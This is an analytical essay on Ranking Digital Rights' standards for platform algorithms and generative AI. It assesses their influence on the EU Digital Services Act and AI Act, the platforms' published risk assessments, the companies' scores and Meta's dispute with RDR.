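ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, objected that the duties in draft Articles 26 and 27, which became Articles 34 and 35, were too vague for platforms or users to foresee what the law would require. Companies had to look for "negative effects" on rights rather than violations, and their countermeasures had to be "reasonable" rather than necessary. The Commission could fill in the details through guidelines and codes of conduct, without a vote in Parliament. ARTICLE 19 wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments and a clear statement that measures such as weakening encryption were never acceptable.

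It warns that platforms under pressure to reduce risks might show fewer people "borderline" posts, which break neither the law nor the platform's rules, until debate on controversial topics almost disappeared. This directly challenges RDR's idea of regulating "reach rather than speech", because a regulator that can push a platform to show a lawful post to fewer people has considerable power over speech, even if the post stays up.

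The problem remains in the final text, which still uses the phrases "negative effects" and "reasonable". *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the risks as a "long list of broad and ambiguous topics". *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* argues that civil society groups should refine the standards over time, and that the Commission should not define them because free expression guarantees bind it directly. That is a good reason to keep officials from deciding what counts as harmful debate. But this approach depends on companies publishing enough for outside groups to criticise, and so far they have not.

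### What the published assessments contain

Platforms published their first risk assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) examined those of Google, Meta, TikTok and X. These reports dealt mostly with harmful posts and bad actors, and much less with the platforms' design. RDR had similarly criticized politicians in 2020 for paying too little attention to platform design.

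In its report, X acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression and self-harm, then cited its ban on posts promoting suicide or self-harm as a countermeasure. The ban does not address heavy use. Google did better by stating that YouTube might stimulate behavioural addictions in children, and it listed measures such as reminders to take a break. Neither Google's report nor the audit explained how anyone had tested whether the reminders work.

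The reviewers' most serious criticism was that the companies' claims about their countermeasures could not be verified, and that most of the data in the reports was already public. Several companies had either not assessed the full range of fundamental rights or not explained how they did so. The reviewers asked for figures such as how many people change a setting from its default, which would show whether Article 38 makes much difference.

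Later reviews have also been critical. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the Commission and national regulators had reviewed the documents to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) then analysed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025. It found five major gaps and little prospect of "meaningful transparency or accountability" from the assessments in their current form (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026).

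The reviewers are campaigners, and ECNL had lobbied for stronger rights assessments, so their disappointment is unsurprising. But their main complaints are easy to check against the published reports. After three rounds, there is also reason to doubt that companies will improve through practice alone.

These findings point to a weakness in RDR's own standard. Its indicators mostly measure whether a company assesses a risk, how regularly, and with what outside checks, so a company could earn credit for regularly assessing its algorithms even if the assessments hardly discuss the algorithms' design. When Meta complained in 2022 that it got no points for publishing results, RDR confirmed that its indicators focused on "procedural transparency". In the same reply, RDR criticised Meta for releasing too little of its assessment of hate speech in India. The criticism was fair, but RDR's methodology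 did not require the details that Meta had left out.

### Shareholders and the due diligence directive

RDR has also tried to get due diligence through Meta's shareholders. In 2022 it helped write a proposal that Meta assess how its targeted advertising business affects human rights, which is roughly what G4c covers. By RDR's count, more than 70 per cent of independent shareholders voted for the proposal, but it failed because Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes.

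The shareholder proposal would have covered Meta's users everywhere. The DSA requires Meta to consider how its advertising systems affect risks only in the EU, but Zuckerberg cannot vote down a legal requirement. The proposal's defeat is a fairly strong argument for a legal duty, at least at companies whose founders control the votes.

RDR also took a position on a broader EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment. It was one of 79 signatories to the joint statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive must be strengthened* (2022). The signatories wanted the law to cover more technology companies, to include harm that follows when customers misuse a product, and to require companies to consult the people affected.

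The signatories also called for civil liability, so that victims could sue. This is in tension with RDR's position on Section 230, which favored disclosure and regulators over lawsuits. The two positions are compatible if companies are liable for their own failures of due diligence and not for each user's post, which is close to what Citron proposes. RDR has not made this distinction explicitly, and a statement with 79 signatories is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

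The directive became law in 2024. Global Network Initiative's *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of* describes duties that cover companies' global operations and are enforced by regulators and through civil liability. These duties would have filled the DSA's gap on harm outside Europe. But in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to drop the EU-wide liability rule and leave lawsuits to national law.

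### Resemblance and influence

The DSA resembles RDR's submission in many places, but RDR was far from alone in asking for these things. AlgorithmWatch's *Our response to the European Commission's planned Digital Services Act* (2020), sent to the same consultation, called for audits of algorithmic systems, public libraries of all advertisements, and data access for researchers. The law includes a version of each. RDR's list of indicators included neither data access nor an advertisement library, although RDR attached its 2020 reports, which had recommended a public advertising database to Congress. RDR based its demand for a human rights commitment on a Council of Europe recommendation, so officials could have found the idea without reading RDR's submission.

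Many groups asked for similar rules, so the law would probably look much the same if RDR had sent nothing. The opt-in rule for advertising went well beyond disclosure, so its adoption would have been better evidence of RDR's influence, but the DSA does not contain it. A Commission document crediting RDR's indicators would be stronger evidence still, but none seems to have surfaced.

RDR appears to have said little about the DSA after 2020. After the law passed, eleven organisations, including ARTICLE 19 and ECNL but not RDR, signed the DSA Human Rights Alliance's *The DSA Must Follow a Human-Rights Centered Enforcement Process*. It welcomed the drafters' adoption of many of the alliance's suggestions.

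## Standards for algorithmic systems and their place in AI governance

The indicators on algorithms that RDR sent to Brussels in September 2020 were only months old. Until 2019, RDR had asked about companies' algorithms only in passing, within an indicator on due diligence.

In February and July 2019, RDR published risk scenarios describing how targeted advertising and algorithms might harm people's rights, along with practices that might prevent the harm. It consulted more than 90 experts and released draft indicators in October. *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (Maréchal, Rogoff et al., 2019) focuses on four dangers: ranking, automated moderation, the reuse of personal data for new purposes, and systems that discriminate or that outsiders can manipulate. RDR had limited resources and looked only at consumer products, so the drafts did not cover AI that companies sell to armies or police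 forces.

The drafts also added freedom from discrimination to the rights RDR covers. Maréchal and colleagues defined discrimination very broadly, writing that "personalization is discrimination" because it treats people differently. By that definition, a music app discriminates when it recommends jazz to jazz fans. The indicators are more sensible, since they mostly measure whether a company has looked for discriminatory effects.

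### The pilot study

In *RDR Corporate Accountability Index*, Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) tested 25 of the draft indicators on Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and three European telecom companies (Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone). They picked the telecom companies because these were among the few known to study the risks of their algorithms. Researchers read each company's public policies, colleagues checked their work, and the companies could comment before the final evaluation. RDR published the findings in March 2020 without scores.

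Telefónica and Vodafone had explicitly committed to human rights in developing and using algorithms, but none of the five American platforms had. Telefónica, Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom disclosed some assessment of the risks, though Deutsche Telekom's covered only privacy. No company had a single policy on how it used algorithms, and none gave clear guidelines for how it trained them. Facebook was fairly open about News Feed, listing factors that affected the ranking and ways to adjust it. Google explained much more about Search than about YouTube.

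The telecom companies' lead is less impressive than it looks. Telefónica mostly sells phone and internet contracts, so a promise about algorithms restricts its business less than the same promise would restrict Facebook's, whose income depends on ranking and targeting.

RDR adopted most of the draft indicators in its 2020 method. It dropped one on telling users about risks to free expression and another on giving them access to the data behind the advertisements they saw. Brouillette and colleagues had listed access to advertising data among the hardest issues in the pilot. RDR kept its questions about algorithm policies and bots, which were also on that list.

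The pilot cited a draft recommendation from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council's ministers adopted the recommendation in April 2020, about three weeks after the pilot came out. Under the recommendation, which isn't binding, governments and companies should protect human rights when they use algorithmic systems. RDR turned principles like these into questions that a researcher can answer from a company's website.

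### Scores since 2020

The 2025 edition, the latest to cover the big platforms, ranked 14 companies and 43 services, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). Microsoft came first with 50 per cent. Companies averaged 21 per cent on algorithmic transparency, the second lowest average of the eight themes in Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025).

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, scored highest on algorithms, with 38 per cent, and Alibaba scored 36, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary in an online library for investors. In RDR's own data, Meta scored 27 per cent, the Korean company Kakao 23, X and the Russian company VK 21 each, Apple 10 and Amazon 8. These scores are a poor guide to which company's users are safest. Apple scored less than half as much as VK on algorithms, but 72 per cent to VK's 10 on how openly it handles government demands.

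The new indicators also explain why today's overall scores look low. Microsoft's score fell from 62 per cent in 2019 to 50 per cent in 2020, and the score of Google's parent, Alphabet, fell from 61 to 48. Ranking Digital Rights attributes most companies' drops that year to the new standards on advertising and algorithms.

Progress since then has been slow. Ndiwalana's *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* reports that fewer than half the companies conducted human rights impact assessments of their algorithms in 2020, 2022 and 2025. Meta now explains more about how it ranks posts, but Microsoft no longer discloses whether it checks its algorithms for discrimination. Only Samsung had made an explicit human rights commitment on algorithms by 2025, and its overall score was 28 per cent.

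The title of Ndiwalana's article overstates its findings. Most companies did not disclose whether users could control the use of their data to develop algorithms, but users may still have had some control. Ndiwalana found that Amazon and Apple offered some for their voice assistants. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the press release for the edition, nonetheless said that companies were training AI on billions of users' data "with no way for users to opt out".

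Alibaba became the first Chinese company to explain in detail how its main algorithms work, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). Ndiwalana attributes this to a 2022 Chinese regulation that requires companies to file basic information with the government about recommendation systems that can sway public opinion. Alibaba seems to have made the disclosure because of a legal duty, not because of RDR's ranking. This is an awkward success for a free expression group, because the duty is to report to a government that censors the internet.

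RDR stopped counting new policies for this edition in August 2024. Its next ranking, released in June 2026, covers telecom companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026). The platforms' scores are therefore more than two years out of date, and the companies have added a lot of AI since then.

### Meta's score and Meta's complaint

RDR scores a company's commitment to human rights under indicator G1, which has three elements covering free expression, privacy, and the development and use of algorithms. Each element earns 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial and zero for none, and the indicator's score is the average. In 2022 RDR gave Meta partial credit on algorithms. If Meta received full credit for the other two elements, its score was (100 + 100 + 50) ÷ 3, or 83 per cent.

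For the algorithmic transparency score, RDR uses only the third element of G1 and averages it with about ten other items, so moving from partial to full credit on that element adds roughly four points. If Meta still had partial credit in 2025, it could have raised its score from 27 per cent to about 31 by rewriting a sentence in a policy, without changing any algorithm.

In 2022, Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote to all 14 companies in that year's Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) ranking, asking each for one improvement. Six replied, and only Meta questioned RDR's standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta said its human rights policy clearly specified how human rights guide its AI research, and asked why RDR had found no commitment.

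Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022) replied that Meta's policy "falls short of actually committing". Meta had written that human rights "guide" its work and that it recognised the importance of the OECD's AI principles, which are non-binding standards agreed by governments. RDR counted this as an implied commitment and gave partial credit. This reading is reasonable, because a company can be guided by something and still decide against it.

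But RDR had been more generous in the pilot. Vodafone wrote in its policy that it was "seeking to ensure" that its AI would fully respect customers' human rights, and Brouillette and colleagues called that a clear commitment, though "seeking to ensure" is hardly firmer than "guide". Vodafone also listed human rights as a main pillar of its policy, which may explain the difference, but Meta had some reason to find the line between full and partial credit unclear.

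Meta also suggested that the standards were unattainable. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) answered that no company had published data on enforcing its own content rules in 2015, but by 2022 companies that didn't were becoming outliers. This is good evidence that companies can meet the older standard on content rules. Telefónica is better evidence for the standards on algorithms, because it had already made the commitment RDR wanted. Each standard may be attainable separately, though no company scored above 50 per cent overall in 2025.

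Another complaint was that RDR expected private messaging services to meet the same standards as social media. RDR replied that Messenger was not encrypted by default at the time and that Meta monitored conversations there with a mix of software and staff that it had not explained. RDR also argued that even an encrypted service like WhatsApp can disclose how it automatically filters messages or restricts accounts.

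Neither side addressed the bigger problem that a disclosure doesn't show what an algorithm does. If a platform explained that its feed favours posts users are likely to comment on, and told them how to change this, it would earn good marks for explaining its ranking. But nobody could tell from the explanation whether abusive posts attract more comments and so reach more people. To find out, researchers would need data on what the feed showed, or test accounts of their own. Guess and colleagues had this kind of access for their 2020 election experiment.

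Better impact assessments could narrow this gap. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which hosted RDR until 2026, applied stricter criteria than RDR when it reviewed technology companies' work on AI. It found that only one assessment came close to meeting those criteria, a study Microsoft had commissioned of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

### Standards for generative AI

*Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, by Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors, proposed standards in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The standards cover consumer services that produce text or still images. They don't directly cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many services share, because users rarely deal with those directly.

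Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models. Under the draft indicators in Ranking Digital Rights' *Call for Feedback* (2023), the travel company would have to name the model and explain how it checked that OpenAI had done enough to address bias. It would also have to say how accurate the chatbot's answers are likely to be and whether the chatbot steers people towards particular bookings. For full credit on auditing, it would need outsiders to test for risks to rights as well as for bias and security. Placing these duties on the travel company is useful because it chose the model for its customers.

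The standard on consent is much weaker. RDR had long held that companies should not train algorithms on personal information unless people explicitly opt in. It kept that rule for data a service uses to adapt a model. But developers train most foundation models on text and images copied from the public web, and asking everyone for permission would be practically impossible. RDR therefore let a service earn full credit if the model's developer clearly explained why it could not seek consent.

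Ranking Digital Rights defended this compromise by arguing that its standards must be attainable, the point on which it had disagreed with Meta a year earlier. The compromise realistically reflects what companies could do in 2023, but it also allows a company to get full marks for explaining why it collected people's data without their consent.

RDR found a better compromise on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model. Retraining a large model for each request would be very expensive. A developer could instead collect requests, leave the data out of the next version and eventually retire the old one. Developers replace their models regularly anyway, so they could do this without immediately giving up the model they have.

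RDR planned to use the indicators in a Generative AI Accountability Scorecard by the end of 2023, and in July of that year it promised the scorecard "soon" in *Provide Feedback on RDR's Draft Generative AI Accountability Indicators*. The scorecard does not seem to have appeared. RDR's move to the World Benchmarking Alliance shortly afterwards may have interrupted the work. In mid-2026, RDR still called the standards preliminary on its website, and in December 2026 none of the six latest posts on its news page was about generative AI.

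A ranking puts pressure on companies by comparing them in public. The generative AI standards are a well-argued proposal, but no company has been scored against them, so none has had to respond.

### RDR's demands and the EU AI Act

Rogoff and colleagues hoped the standards would also inform legislation. They wanted every country to have a comprehensive data protection law and a general legal framework for AI. Most specifically, they asked lawmakers to require AI services to publish how often they refuse prompts, much as social media companies report how many posts they remove. They noted that the EU's draft AI Act did not require this.

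The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does little about the ranking systems that RDR has worried about since 2019. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks from their algorithms, though Ndiwalana attributes this duty to the AI Act. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to treat the largest social networks' recommendation systems as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban, but the final law left them out.

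The Act's high-risk list does include software that places targeted job advertisements, one of RDR's older concerns, and developers of such software must manage risks to fundamental rights. But the separate fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A social network could therefore target job advertisements without doing an assessment. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers would have to do one and notify a regulator of the results, but would not have to publish them.

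RDR's standard on impact assessments isn't binding, but it applies to all of a company's algorithms in consumer products, which is far more than the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover. Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like hiring and credit to December 2027 at the latest.

The AI Act and RDR's draft standards overlap most closely on chatbots. Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. RDR's draft indicator has the same requirement and almost the same exception. The Commission included this rule in its first proposal in 2021, two years before RDR's standards, so RDR can't have inspired it.

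Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give technical information to companies that build on their models. The travel company would need this information to check the model it rents. The Act doesn't require consent for training or a way to unlearn personal data, and leaves both to data protection law.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists loss of human control over AI as one of these risks. Rogoff and colleagues thought existential risk had taken too much attention away from harms that people already suffer, though they did not dismiss dangers of this kind. The Act's strictest rules for models therefore partly address a problem that RDR chose to leave out of its standards.

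RDR's standards have had little documented influence on AI law. RDR specifically recommended one addition to the AI Act, a requirement that companies report refused prompts, but the final Act does not include it. RDR took principles from the Council of Europe's draft recommendation, not the other way around.

RDR has a clearer audience among investors. In April 2025, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025) used the new ranking to press technology companies for stronger safeguards. Companies have become less responsive. Access Now wrote to them again after the 2025 edition, with requests that included some about algorithms, and by 20 October only Meta and Microsoft had replied.
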